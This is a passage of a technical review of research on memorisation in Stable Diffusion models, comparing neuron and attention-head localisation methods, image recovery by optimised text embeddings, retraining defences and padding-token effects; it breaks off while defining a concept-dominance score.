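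Their definition of "unusually high" is loose. A head qualifies if its score exceeds the layer's upper quartile by 0.15 times the interquartile range, whereas the usual convention for outliers is 1.5 times. With eight heads per layer, their upper quartile is the sixth-lowest score, so at most two heads in a layer can qualify.

Still, the sum of the highest scores in layers 0 and 3 separated memorised from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.984 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.962 on 2.0. Part of this separation may be due to differences in prompt style, because the ordinary prompts came from COCO, users of image generators and GPT-4, while the memorised ones are web captions, many of them product names.

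### Switching off the heads

To test whether the heads matter for copying, Lian and colleagues reduced the outputs of three heads in each of layers 0 to 3. Reducing the three highest-scoring heads lowered SSCD substantially, reducing three random heads lowered it moderately, and reducing the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. The moderate effect makes sense because three random heads out of eight include about one of the top three on average.

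Setting the top heads' outputs to zero lowered SSCD from 0.512 to 0.158 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also lowered the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.248, a serious loss on that scale. Lian and colleagues therefore developed a milder intervention. If $H^c$ is a head's output with the prompt and $H^u$ its output without it, the difference $R = H^c - H^u$ is the direction in which the prompt moves the output. They remove the part of $H^c$ that lies along this direction:

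$$\tilde H^c = H^c - \lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c, R\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

The default strength is $\lambda = 1$. If $H^u$ is (1, 0) and $H^c$ is (1, 2), then $R$ is (0, 2) and the new output is (1, 0), the same as without the prompt. But if $H^c$ is (2, 0), then $R$ is (1, 0) and the new output is (0, 0), so the head loses its entire output. The amount removed depends on the direction of the change rather than its size.

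The projection reduced copying as much as zeroing did but kept the CLIP score at 0.259. It did modestly better than older methods. At comparable settings, Ren and colleagues' rescaling of attention gave an SSCD score of 0.179 and a CLIP score of 0.247, and Wen and colleagues' adjustment gave 0.187 and 0.253. Using two heads per layer instead of three made little difference; the SSCD score was 0.169.

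The next table shows the results for different groups of layers, with three heads per layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four in 2.0.

| Layers changed | SSCD, version 1.4 | CLIP, version 1.4 | SSCD, version 2.0 | CLIP, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
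| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |
| 4–15 | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.235 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 | 0.146 | 0.221 |

The first four layers clearly matter most, but the deeper ones also contribute. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing only layers 12 to 15 lowered SSCD by more than 0.11 with almost no drop in the CLIP score. These layers are in the up blocks, which NeMo doesn't search because no single value layer there had much effect, though several together evidently do. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, changing only layers 0 and 1 barely reduced copying (0.598), while layers 4 to 7 mattered more than in the older model.

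Blocking these heads barely affected ordinary prompts in a test on 500 COCO captions. With the projection applied, the CLIP score in Stable Diffusion 1.4 went from 0.3386 to 0.3390 and FID from 85.47 to 85.49 (FID is always high for so few images). This is evidence against the idea that these heads simply let in the most text, in which case blocking them would weaken every prompt. Ordinary prompts apparently get enough information through the other heads, while copying depends more on these. The lower CLIP score for memorised prompts may be partly unavoidable, because the CLIP model in this study was also trained on LAION. Its training data probably included the memorised images with their captions, so it may score an exact copy higher than a new picture that fits the caption equally well.

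Lian and colleagues also tested their method on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Only 32 of the 500 prompts gave an SSCD score above 0.30. The method lowered the average score from 0.337 to 0.222, but this is weak evidence about copying in newer models because the starting average was already far below the score of a copy.

### Do the heads contain NeMo's neurons?

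The neurons of a value layer are divided evenly among its heads, so Lian and colleagues could check what share of NeMo's neurons belong to the heads they had selected. The share averaged 61.40% over all the layers and 77.14% in layers 0 to 3. They take this as a sign that the two methods agree, but they don't compare it with the overlap expected by chance.

At the default setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4, they select three of eight heads per layer, so a random choice would cover $3/8 = 37.5\%$ of the neurons. The figure for layers 0 to 3 is about twice that. The comparison for all layers depends on where they selected heads. If they selected three in every layer, 61.40% is about 1.6 times the 37.5% expected by chance. If they selected heads only in layers 0 to 3, neurons in deeper layers could not be covered. The two percentages would then imply that roughly 80% of NeMo's neurons are in the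 first four layers, and chance would give about 30%.

The agreement is real but partial, because even in the early layers nearly a quarter of NeMo's neurons are outside the selected heads. The agreement may also have little to do with memorisation, since some heads could respond strongly to almost any text and so contain many active neurons. Heads selected for a different memorised prompt would be a better baseline than random ones. If they covered as many of the neurons, that would also be evidence that different images use the same heads.

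### Are both findings compatible?

Copying an image can require both cross-attention and the feed-forward layers, because the feed-forward layers process what cross-attention brings in from the text. Blocking either one could therefore stop the copying. The first denoising step is enough to choose which attention heads or feed-forward weights to change. Lian and colleagues pick their heads at that step. When Kowalczuk and colleagues chose feed-forward weights from that step alone, only 1% of verbatim images still appeared.

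Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorisation resides in one compact set of feed-forward weights, while Lian and colleagues call the early attention heads its primary drivers. These stronger claims can't both be complete, because changing either part prevents copies even when the other stays intact, so neither is sufficient by itself. The feed-forward study also can't confirm that early layers matter most, because its rule selects the top 1% of every row in every layer and so tends to find weights at all depths whether or not they matter.

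The two studies also give different kinds of evidence about sharing. A single list of feed-forward weights works even for images that weren't used to choose it, whereas Lian and colleagues select heads separately for each prompt. They found a common region, the first four layers, and a common number of heads, but the heads themselves could differ between images. NeMo's recurring neurons are a hint that they sometimes do. The first value layer has 40 neurons per head, so neuron 25 is in the first head and neuron 221 is in the sixth. The two iPhone-case neurons, 507 and 517, are both in the seventh head of their layer, which has 80 neurons per head. A direct test of sharing would be to choose a fixed set of heads from ten prompts and suppress it for all the others.

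Even if different images relied on the same heads, those heads might not do the same thing for each image. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention*, reducing attention to the end marker works well against verbatim copies but is counterproductive for template copies, where that attention is already lower than normal in the early steps. The semantic-control score measures only how far attention changes, so changes in opposite directions can score equally high.

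## Does switching off these neurons remove the image from the model?

After NeMo or pruning, a memorised caption usually no longer produces its training image. Either the image is gone from the model, or this caption no longer leads to it. Retrying the caption can't distinguish the two, so Kowalczuk and colleagues, including all five NeMo researchers, looked for other inputs that would still produce the image. They found one for almost every image that NeMo had apparently removed.

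### Searching for another input

They start from a model in which NeMo's neurons are off, or from which they have deleted the top 1% of feed-forward weights by Wanda score. From then on the model stays fixed. They take the text embedding $y$ of the memorised caption and adjust its numbers by gradient descent until the denoiser reconstructs the training image better:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\nabla_y \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\rVert_2^2$$

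This is the ordinary training loss, except that the embedding changes instead of the weights. Every step uses new noise and new timesteps, so the optimised embedding has to work from any seed. After 50 steps with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the model generates ten images from the embedding. The memorisation rate is the share of training images for which at least one of the ten generated images has an SSCD score above 0.7.

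| Model and change | Rate with the caption | Rate with the optimised embedding | SSCD score with the caption | SSCD score with the optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, feed-forward weights deleted | 0% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, feed-forward weights deleted | 0% | 53% | 0.09 | 0.70 |

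The figures for version 2.0 cover only 32 images, all of which the unmodified model clearly copied. NeMo's default settings did not stop this copying, so the researchers used a stronger version of the search.

With NeMo's neurons switched off, a single optimisation step brought back 73% of the images in version 1.4. The paper describes such changes as small, but the first step changes the text embedding by roughly a tenth. The optimiser, Adam, initially moves each number by about the learning rate, here 0.1, and the numbers in a text embedding have a typical size of about 1.

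Template copies also returned, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared foregrounds separately, using Di and colleagues' method. The optimisation raised the share of copied foregrounds from 0% to 35% in the model modified with NeMo and from 0% to 24% in the model with feed-forward weights deleted. Both figures exceed the 14% that the unmodified model had copied from the original captions, probably because the optimisation targets one particular training image, including details that a template prompt leaves to chance.

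### Could the optimisation describe any image?

A text embedding has more than three times as many numbers as the latent of a finished image, so gradient descent might be able to find an embedding for any picture. In that case, getting the images back would not be evidence that the model had memorised them.

The search can find embeddings that produce images the model has not memorised. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on each of 100 unmemorised COCO photographs, and all of them scored above 0.7. The existence of an embedding that produces an image is therefore no evidence that the model has memorised it, so any evidence of memorisation has to come from how quickly the search succeeds.

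| Optimisation steps | Memorised images, NeMo | Memorised images, feed-forward weights deleted | Images not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

(The paper gives both 72% and 73% for the deletion at 50 steps, and both 0% and 2% for the images that were not memorised.)

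Images that were not memorised typically needed about 500 steps. Pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated itself, which it can certainly draw, needed about 200. So memorised images don't return quickly just because they are easy for the model to draw. The comparison is strict because the researchers tested the images that were not memorised on the undamaged model.

The embedding's length (its norm) gives similar evidence. Ordinary captions have embedding lengths near 250, and a search over possible prompts found none outside 220 to 280. For images that were not memorised, the optimisation had to make the embedding much longer. When the researchers kept the length below 220, memorised images still returned within 50 steps, even after pruning, while images that were not memorised took 10,000 steps.

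Starting the search from the memorised caption might also have made the images easier to recover, so the researchers repeated it from random numbers. After 50 steps, 99% of the images returned with NeMo's neurons off, and 78% returned with feed-forward weights deleted. At 10, 25 and 50 steps, the NeMo rates match those from the caption start to the percentage point, which is closer than separate runs would normally agree. The rates for the feed-forward deletion differ between the two starts and support the same conclusion.

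The objection therefore fails for a search limited to 50 steps. But the procedure needs the training image and full access to the model, so it is a diagnostic test, not a practical way to extract unknown images. Kowalczuk and colleagues also searched for a written prompt that would bring the memorised images back, using UnlearnDiffAtk, the program that had recovered churches and parachutes after concept erasure. They found none. Pruning may therefore protect well against people who can only type prompts, although one program's failure doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

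### Do stronger deletions help?

With a stricter NeMo threshold, 0.288 instead of 0.428, 88% of the verbatim images were still recoverable. To block the optimised embeddings, the researchers ran NeMo on them, switched off the additional neurons it found, and searched for new embeddings, repeating this five times. By the fourth round, none of the embeddings NeMo had processed produced copies any more, but a new search still found embeddings that reproduced 99% of the images.

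Deleting more feed-forward weights did work eventually:

| Feed-forward weights deleted | Memorisation rate with optimised embeddings | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

Deleting 10% of the weights also made the model produce poor images for paraphrases of the memorised captions, and the CLIP score for those paraphrases fell from 0.37 to 0.33. Kowalczuk and colleagues infer that the deleted weights also encode ordinary concepts in the memorised pictures, such as a woman in a portrait.

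It is less certain that these deletions removed the images. A badly damaged model might need more than 50 steps to produce any particular picture, memorised or not. Running the same search for other images in the damaged model would show how much of the fall from 73% to 1% is due to general damage.

A more selective deletion gives better evidence that the feed-forward weights matter for individual images. When the researchers used each image's own caption to choose which weights to delete, 46% of the images returned, compared with 73% when they used all 500 prompts. Wanda scores therefore seem to identify weights that matter for a particular image, even if deleting them often isn't enough to remove it.

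### Is memorisation local?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude more broadly that memorisation isn't inherently local. They support this with measurements of the text embeddings, the activations and the lists of selected weights.

For one memorised image, 100 searches started from random embeddings and another 100 from the embeddings of ordinary captions. Every search succeeded within 50 steps, and nearly all the optimised embeddings stayed close to where they had started. On average, they ended up further apart than the starting points. So an input doesn't need to be in one particular region of the embedding space to trigger the image.

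But scattered triggers are weak evidence that the image is scattered across the weights, because a single neuron can respond equally to inputs that are far apart. For example, a neuron that computes $0.6y_1 + 0.8y_2$ outputs 3 for (5, 0), (0, 3.75), (−3, 6) and infinitely many other inputs. If this neuron alone triggered the image whenever its output reached 3, the triggers would be spread throughout the space.

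For the activations, the researchers used the same starting noise each time and recorded each layer's activations $a(y)$ in the first denoising step. Their discrepancy is the average squared distance between pairs:

$$D = \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\ \lVert a(y_i) - a(y_j)\rVert_2^2$$

In the value layers, 100 embeddings that trigger the same image gave about the same discrepancy as the captions of 100 different memorised images. In the feed-forward layers, the discrepancy for the embeddings was only slightly lower than for the captions. The researchers had expected embeddings that trigger the same image to have similar activations.

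For the value layers, however, this result mostly follows from the embeddings being scattered. A value layer multiplies the text embedding by a fixed matrix, so embeddings that are far apart will usually give activations that are far apart. The discrepancy also combines all the neurons in a layer, so a few neurons could respond identically to all 100 embeddings without lowering it much.

When the researchers extended the comparison to the rest of the U-Net, they found that the discrepancy was clearly higher for different images than for different triggers of one image in layers that work directly on the image representation, such as the query matrices of self-attention. This gap widened deeper in the network. They consider this unsurprising, since different images need different outputs. One would also expect it if many triggers lead to the same stored picture.

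The lists of selected weights varied as well. The feed-forward lists overlapped no more for different triggers of one image than for different images, and much the same was true of NeMo's lists. For different triggers of one image, agreement between NeMo's lists was about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the others, although a layer with nothing selected counts as perfect agreement.

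This variation between triggers is a serious problem for anyone who wants a definitive list of an image's weights. But both methods select weights by their response to a particular input, so the lists would differ between triggers even if the same later weights always produced the picture. NeMo's lists also depend on the order in which it tests the neurons. The paper's abstract also reports that different pruning methods select inconsistent weights for the same image. However, NeMo searches only value layers and the other method searches only feed-forward layers, so their selections could not have overlapped.

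Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that signs of locality might exist in self-attention or convolutional layers, where neither method selects weights. Their results are strong evidence against the lists these methods produce, but do not rule out a small group of weights elsewhere that every trigger depends on.

### Retraining the whole model

Since they could not find a group of weights to delete, Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all of them. Their method works as follows:

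1. Switch off NeMo's neurons and generate several new images from each memorised caption. These have similar content to the training image but don't copy it.
2. Find an optimised embedding that triggers the original training image.
3. Train the model to produce the new images from that embedding.
4. Train on ordinary LAION images and captions at the same time, to preserve the model's other abilities.
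5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, searching for new embeddings in each pass through the images. The searches start alternately from the captions and from random numbers.

Five passes took a little over two hours on one processor, according to the researchers' formula. The researchers compared the result with two concept-erasure methods, ESD and Concept Ablation, and with SISS, a method for removing chosen training images.

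| Method | Memorisation rate with the caption | Memorisation rate with the optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11% | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% |
| SISS | – | 39% |
| Retraining with optimised embeddings | 0% | 2% |

The concept-erasure methods failed almost completely, even though the researchers ran them for 10 and 15 times as long as their inventors had. These methods normally suppress a whole subject or style. Here the researchers trained them against one caption or paraphrases of it, which probably explains why other embeddings still produced the memorised image. For seven captions, every paraphrase also triggered the memorised image, so Concept Ablation had no suitable images to train on.

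SISS did better, and the comparison slightly understates its performance. The researchers could not assemble the training data SISS needs for nine of the 112 images and counted those images as failures, which accounts for about eight of the 39 percentage points.

When the researchers retrained the model for five passes on ordinary LAION images alone, 98% of the memorised images could still return. When they trained only on the new images, none returned, but FID rose to 30.96. Training on both improved FID from 14.44 to 13.61. The retrained model still had a worse average PickScore rank than NeMo's version (3.19 against 2.97), so people would probably notice a small loss of quality. One more pass over ordinary images improved the rank to 2.74, with a memorisation rate of 3%. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the method reduced the memorisation rate after optimisation to 6%.

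Some images could still be recovered even after this method was used. The recovery rate rose from 2% to 29% when the search used 100 optimisation steps from random starts instead of 50 from the captions. It fell to 5% when the retraining also used 100 steps. Calling an image "removed" therefore means that a search of a certain length fails to recover it.

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that the success of full retraining supports their view that memorisation spreads across the model. They also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a pair of much smaller matrices for each layer. It failed even after 50 passes, and they conclude that removal needs global changes. But they had applied LoRA to all the fully connected layers and, in a second run, to the convolutional layers too. Its failure therefore shows that this restricted kind of change is inadequate, wherever in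 the network the image is. Full retraining can change whichever weights matter without anyone having to identify them, so it would also succeed if only a few did.

### A trigger or a store?

With NeMo's neurons off, the model still reproduced 99% of the images almost exactly, so the images must come from weights that remained in use. This refutes the claim that these neurons store the images, but it agrees with the narrower claim in *Finding NeMo* that they carry the caption's trigger for copying, while other parts of the network do the copying.

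The evidence is less clear for the feed-forward weights. The deleted 1% can't have been the only place the model stored the 72% of images that returned. But those images returned less exactly than after NeMo, and more than a quarter of the images did not return within 50 steps, so the deleted weights may include part of what the model needs to draw them.

Neither result shows that the image is stored across the whole model. If a small group of convolutional weights stored the image, and many routes led to it from the text, blocking one route would have the same effect.

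The copying can also stop without any change to the weights. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, examined which positions in the text embedding trigger the copying. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the end marker. CLIP's training directly optimised only the end marker's vector to represent the whole sentence, and the padding vectors are nearly identical to it. All the memorised prompts known from earlier research have fewer than 40 tokens, so each has more than 30 of these near-copies.

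Kim and No set different parts of the embedding to zero for 458 memorised prompts and compared the output with the model's original output for the same prompt.

| Change to the text embedding | SSCD score with the original output |
|---|---|
| Zero the end marker | 0.95 |
| Zero the prompt's words | 0.42 |
| Zero the padding | 0.07 |
| Zero the end marker and the padding | 0.04 |
| Replace the words and end marker with the average padding vector | 0.50 |

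Zeroing the end marker alone makes little difference because the padding repeats it, but zeroing the padding stops nearly all the copying. The word vectors' influence is described as minimal, but this understates it, because zeroing them brought the average score below 0.5, the threshold Kim and No use to define a copy.

Filling the padding with exclamation marks instead of end markers reduced the score to 0.14, and also zeroing the one remaining end marker reduced it to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the combined change lowered the CLIP score only from 0.35 to 0.34. Neither change altered the model's weights, so an image can stop appearing, with little harm to other pictures, while everything the model has learned about it remains.

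The padding probably also affects which neurons NeMo finds. NeMo averages each value neuron's output over all 77 positions. With a 20-token caption, the end marker and padding fill 56 of those positions, or nearly three quarters, so a neuron that responds strongly to their shared vector will have a high average. The padding may also help explain why optimised embeddings succeeded where written prompts failed. A written prompt always fills the padding with near copies of a single vector, whereas optimisation can set the numbers at each position independently.

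Kim and No also argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes so few exact copies more because of its new text encoder, which no longer fills the padding with repeated end markers, than because its makers removed duplicates from the training data. Both changes came in the same version, so comparing it with the earlier one can't establish which mattered more.

### From the trigger to the copy

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, followed what happens in the latent once a memorised caption has had its effect. At any step, the predicted noise implies an estimate of the finished image:

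$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

At the first step, the input $x_T$ is almost pure noise. With an empty prompt, the denoiser predicts roughly $x_T$ itself. With a memorised caption, it predicts the noise minus a small multiple of the training image:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_T, e_\emptyset) \approx x_T, \qquad \epsilon_\theta(x_T, e_p) \approx x_T - c\,x_0, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}$$

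Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions by the guidance scale $s$, so the combined prediction is about $x_T - s\,c\,x_0$. Putting this into the formula for the estimate gives

$$\hat x_0 \approx s\,x_0$$

At the usual scale of 7.5, the first estimate points towards the training image but is about 7.5 times too strong. The actual match is looser than the formula implies. For memorised prompts, the median cosine similarity between the change caused by the caption and the training image was about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

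To see how this early overestimate leads to a copy, Kim and colleagues approximated each later latent as a mixture of the training image and the starting noise:

$$x_t \approx w_0\,x_0 + w_T\,x_T$$

In the mixture used for training, the image's weight $w_0$ would be $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and the noise's weight $w_T$ would be $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. For memorised prompts with guidance, $w_0$ grows faster than this and $w_T$ vanishes sooner. Since only the noise differs between seeds, all seeds soon lead to nearly the same latent.

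The total deviation from the expected shares correlated with the amount of copying at 0.92. This is less impressive than it seems because the total includes the late steps, when a latent that contains much of the training image is already nearly a finished copy. The variation between the latents of different seeds after ten of the 50 steps is a better test of the early steps. Its correlation with copying was about 0.71.

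This account explains how a trigger leads to a copy, but not where the image is stored. Guidance can only amplify an image that the denoiser already predicts from the caption, and that prediction depends on the network's weights. Amplification may also help explain why one optimisation step so often reversed NeMo's effect, since the step might only need to restore a weak signal towards the image for guidance to amplify it into a copy.

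It also suggests that the caption matters most at the beginning. Jain and colleagues had already prevented copies by leaving guidance off during the early steps and turning it on later. In a revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues derive how the caption's early effect on the latent changes the denoiser's next prediction for an empty prompt. Once enough of the training image is in the latent, the denoiser may be able to complete it with little further input from the caption.

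## Are the neurons found for concepts different from those found for memorised images?

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf and colleagues distinguish concept neurons, which generate a particular concept, from neurons that memorise a certain prompt. They suggest that an adjusted version of NeMo might find concept neurons. Nobody appears to have published such a version or measured how much the two groups overlap. So far the distinction is only a definition, and it may not match a real division inside the model.

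Adapting NeMo to find concept neurons would require a different stopping rule. NeMo stops adding neurons once images from different seeds no longer resemble each other, but images for an ordinary prompt such as "a podcast cover" usually differ before any neuron is switched off. The search would instead have to check whether the picture still shows a podcast cover. An ordinary prompt produces only a blur after one denoising step, so the search would probably need finished images. With 50 steps instead of one, a 15-second search would take about 13 minutes, which is still practical.

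### Why the existing lists can't be compared

The next table compares four searches: Cones (Liu et al.), ConceptPrune (Chavhan et al.), NeMo, and Chavhan et al.'s search for weights shared by many memorised prompts (the shared-subspace study).

| Search | Unit | Layers | Contrast set | Score | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | Single weight | Key and value matrices of attention | Pictures of others of the same kind, such as other cats | Weight times gradient | A new subject appears |
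| ConceptPrune | Single weight | Second feed-forward matrix | Prompts without the concept | Wanda score | The concept disappears |
| Shared-subspace study | Single weight | Second feed-forward matrix | Empty prompt | Wanda score | Copying stops |
| NeMo | Neuron | Cross-attention value layers in the down and middle blocks | 50,000 captions on all subjects | z-score, then a test of each neuron | Copying stops |

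Cones, ConceptPrune and NeMo differ in almost every column. The only match is the unit, which is the same for Cones and ConceptPrune. The lists from ConceptPrune and NeMo can't overlap, because ConceptPrune searches feed-forward layers and NeMo searches attention layers. The lack of overlap is therefore not evidence that concepts and memorised images use different neurons.

Cones and NeMo search some of the same matrices, so their results can be compared there. Cones selects about 1.32% of the attention weights for one subject, so an average value-layer neuron, which has 768 incoming weights, would have about ten of them. If NeMo's neurons for a memorised picture of a cat had far more than ten of the weights that Cones selects for a cat per neuron, the two methods would be finding related parts of the model. But deleting the Cones weights makes a subject appear, so even a large overlap would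 be hard to interpret.

Low overlap would be hard to interpret too, because the lists for closely related concepts can differ a great deal. In work on selective fine-tuning, Mansi and colleagues compared the weights their method selected for "Cat" with those for "Cat on a Table". The two prompts shared seven weights and had 17 and 20 "for themselves". The shared weights make up 23% of the combined list if those figures include the seven, and 16% if they don't. If the lists for two prompts about a cat overlap so little, a memorised photograph of a cat could easily have a different list from "cat" without using a separate part of the model.

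### How the contrast set decides the label

ConceptPrune and the shared-subspace study are much easier to compare because their methods are nearly the same. They differ mainly in the prompts they compare. ConceptPrune compares "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with "a cat", while the shared-subspace study compares a memorised caption with an empty string.

This choice can decide whether a weight counts as a concept weight or a memorisation weight. One memorised caption is for a DC All Stars podcast. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input with the following norms. The numbers are invented, and each set contains the same number of prompts because the norm grows with the size of the set.

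| Prompts | Norm of the input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 2 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary prompts on other subjects | 3 | 1.5 |
| Memorised podcast caption | 6 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary prompts for podcast covers | 7 | 3.5 |

Suppose also that a score of 2.8 is enough to be among the highest in the row. The weight scores 3.0 on the memorised caption, so it qualifies. The search then lists it as a memorisation weight if the comparison is the empty prompt, where it scores only 1.0, but leaves it out if the comparison is ordinary prompts for podcast covers, where it scores 3.5.

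The same weight can also be a concept weight. It scores 3.5 for ordinary podcast covers (the target) and 1.5 for other subjects (the reference), so ConceptPrune's rule selects it. This weight responds to podcast covers in general, and the memorised caption is one example of them. A weight whose input had a norm of 9 for the memorised caption would be a better candidate for a memorisation weight, because its score of 4.5 would also exceed the score for ordinary podcast covers.

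NeMo's z-scores depend on the contrast set in the same way. A neuron with an activation of 1.0 for the memorised caption has a z-score of 6 if its activations for captions on all subjects have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If its mean for podcast captions is 0.9, with the same standard deviation, its z-score against those captions is only 1. Replacing NeMo's 50,000 general captions with captions on the memorised caption's subject would be simple and would remove many neurons that merely respond to the subject.

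However, a stricter contrast set can also make concept neurons and memorisation neurons look separate when they aren't. Suppose a weight is necessary for generating both podcast covers in general and the memorised one, and its input is equally strong for both. A search that uses ordinary podcast covers as the reference will leave this weight out, even though deleting it would stop the copying. If a second search reverses the comparison, no weight can be on both lists for the same denoising step, because its score for the memorised caption can't be both higher and lower than its score for the ordinary prompts.

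In ConceptPrune's control experiment, the selection rule assigns each weight to at most one of two sets at any one step, either Van Gogh's style or the painted object. The two sets therefore cannot overlap within a step, so their separation there is not evidence that style and object depend on different weights. Chavhan and colleagues describe the sets as disentangled, and the evidence for a real difference is that deleting one set removed the style and deleting the other removed the object. For memorised images, too, the effects of switching neurons off are better evidence than the lists of neurons.

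Another problem with using the empty prompt as a reference is that the denoiser may have learned some training images so thoroughly that they affect its predictions even without a caption. Comparing a memorised caption with an empty one would then subtract part of the memorisation. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) looks for such images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tests each memorised image with its own caption, another memorised image's caption, and no caption. It also compares memorised images with other training images, so that the two groups differ only in how strongly the model has memorised them. Searches for memorisation weights could use the same kind of control.

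### Evidence for overlap

The best evidence that the two kinds of neuron overlap comes from neurons that NeMo finds repeatedly. Neurons 25 and 221 in the first value layer together account for 17% of the verbatim prompts, or about 19 of 112. NeMo typically lists four neurons for a verbatim prompt. Even if all four always came from the first layer, which has 320 neurons, random selection would put any one neuron on only one or two of the 112 lists. These two must therefore do something that is necessary for many memorised prompts.

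Hintersdorf and colleagues associate neuron 25 with pictures of people. In their examples, switching off this neuron alone stopped the copying and gave varied images, with seeds that were not part of NeMo's search. Neuron 25 therefore looks like a concept neuron that the copying depends on. If the model needs a signal for "person" to reproduce a particular portrait, NeMo would identify the neuron that provides the signal, and that neuron would also respond to portraits the model has not memorised.

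The description of neuron 221 is less consistent, since the main text links it to podcast covers but a figure caption links it to people. That caption is almost identical to the one for neuron 25, so the mention of people may be a copying error. Both descriptions could also be right, because podcast covers often show the host. The difference matters for testing the neuron, because a neuron for podcast covers should affect different ordinary prompts from a neuron for people.

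Neurons 507 and 517 in the third value layer recur for template prompts about iPhone cases. When the researchers switched both off together, the pictures became more varied. But a shop may photograph every case in the same position and change only the printed design, as in the example of the room with different carpets. The two neurons could then be tied to one repeated photograph and have little to do with iPhone cases in general. The same doubt applies to the podcast covers if several of them share a layout. Neurons that recur across prompts are therefore evidence that the prompts share something, but it could be either a subject or a duplicated image.

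Di and colleagues argue that memorisation occurs "at the concept level rather than the prompt level". They found that the images generated from one prompt can match several training images, so they grouped related prompts into clusters. For each cluster, they combined the neurons that NeMo had found for its prompts and switched off the whole set for every prompt in the cluster. Some images were still verbatim copies. By "concept" they mean a group of memorised prompts, which is narrower than a subject such as podcast covers. They studied how copies share neurons, but did not test whether those neurons also matter for new pictures.

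### Evidence for separation

CLIP scores suggest that switching off memorisation neurons usually doesn't remove the subject from the image, so these neurons are probably not essential for it. With the neurons NeMo found switched off, the typical score fell from 0.32 to 0.31 for verbatim prompts and stayed at 0.31 for template prompts. Adding ten random tokens to a verbatim prompt also stopped the copying, but it lowered the score to 0.28, so more of the prompt's meaning was lost.

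This test is more relevant than the ones with COCO captions because it uses the memorised captions. If the model could no longer draw podcast covers, the score for a podcast caption should fall. But the reported scores are medians, so they would fall only slightly even if the images for all of the roughly 19 prompts that depend on neurons 25 and 221 lost their subject.

Many of the captions also make it hard to judge whether the concept survived. One is a headline saying that the actress Anna Kendrick is writing a book of personal essays. A new image might show a different woman, Kendrick in another pose, or a book cover. Each result would suggest something different about a neuron associated with people, but a single CLIP score can't reliably distinguish them.

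A neuron can also contribute to a concept without being necessary for it. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that other neurons can take over when memorisation neurons are off. If neuron 25 is one of several that represent people, switching it off could stop an easily disrupted copy while the others still produce a person. The neuron would then contribute to both but be essential only for the copy. So the CLIP scores are good evidence that most memorised images depend on some neurons that aren't needed to draw their subjects, but they aren't good evidence that those neurons have no role in drawing them.

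The evidence on concept neurons has a similar gap. Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune with prompts that gave the title of a painting followed by the artist's name. If the model had memorised some of these paintings, deleting the neurons may have stopped it from copying them as well as removing the artist's style. The study measured the similarity between the image and the prompt, which would fall in both cases. Comparing images generated before and after the deletion with the actual paintings would show how much of the effect involved copying.

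Kowalczuk and colleagues treat removing a concept and removing one memorised image as different tasks, because concept-erasure methods failed on memorised images. This failure is a reason to use different methods for the two tasks, but we can't tell from it whether the same neurons are involved.

### Concepts that behave almost like copies

Some concepts are hard to distinguish from memorised images. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025, revised 2026) studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another. Their main example is "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion draws the castle from every seed but rarely the coaster. Photographs of this castle nearly all look alike, while coasters come in many shapes, colours and materials. Jeong and Lee suspected that a concept dominates when its training images vary little.

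To measure dominance, they asked a vision-language model five yes-or-no questions about each concept in an image. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of yes answers for the dominant concept and the other one, the score is

$$\text{dominance} = \frac{C_1\,(5 - C_2)}{25}\times 100$$

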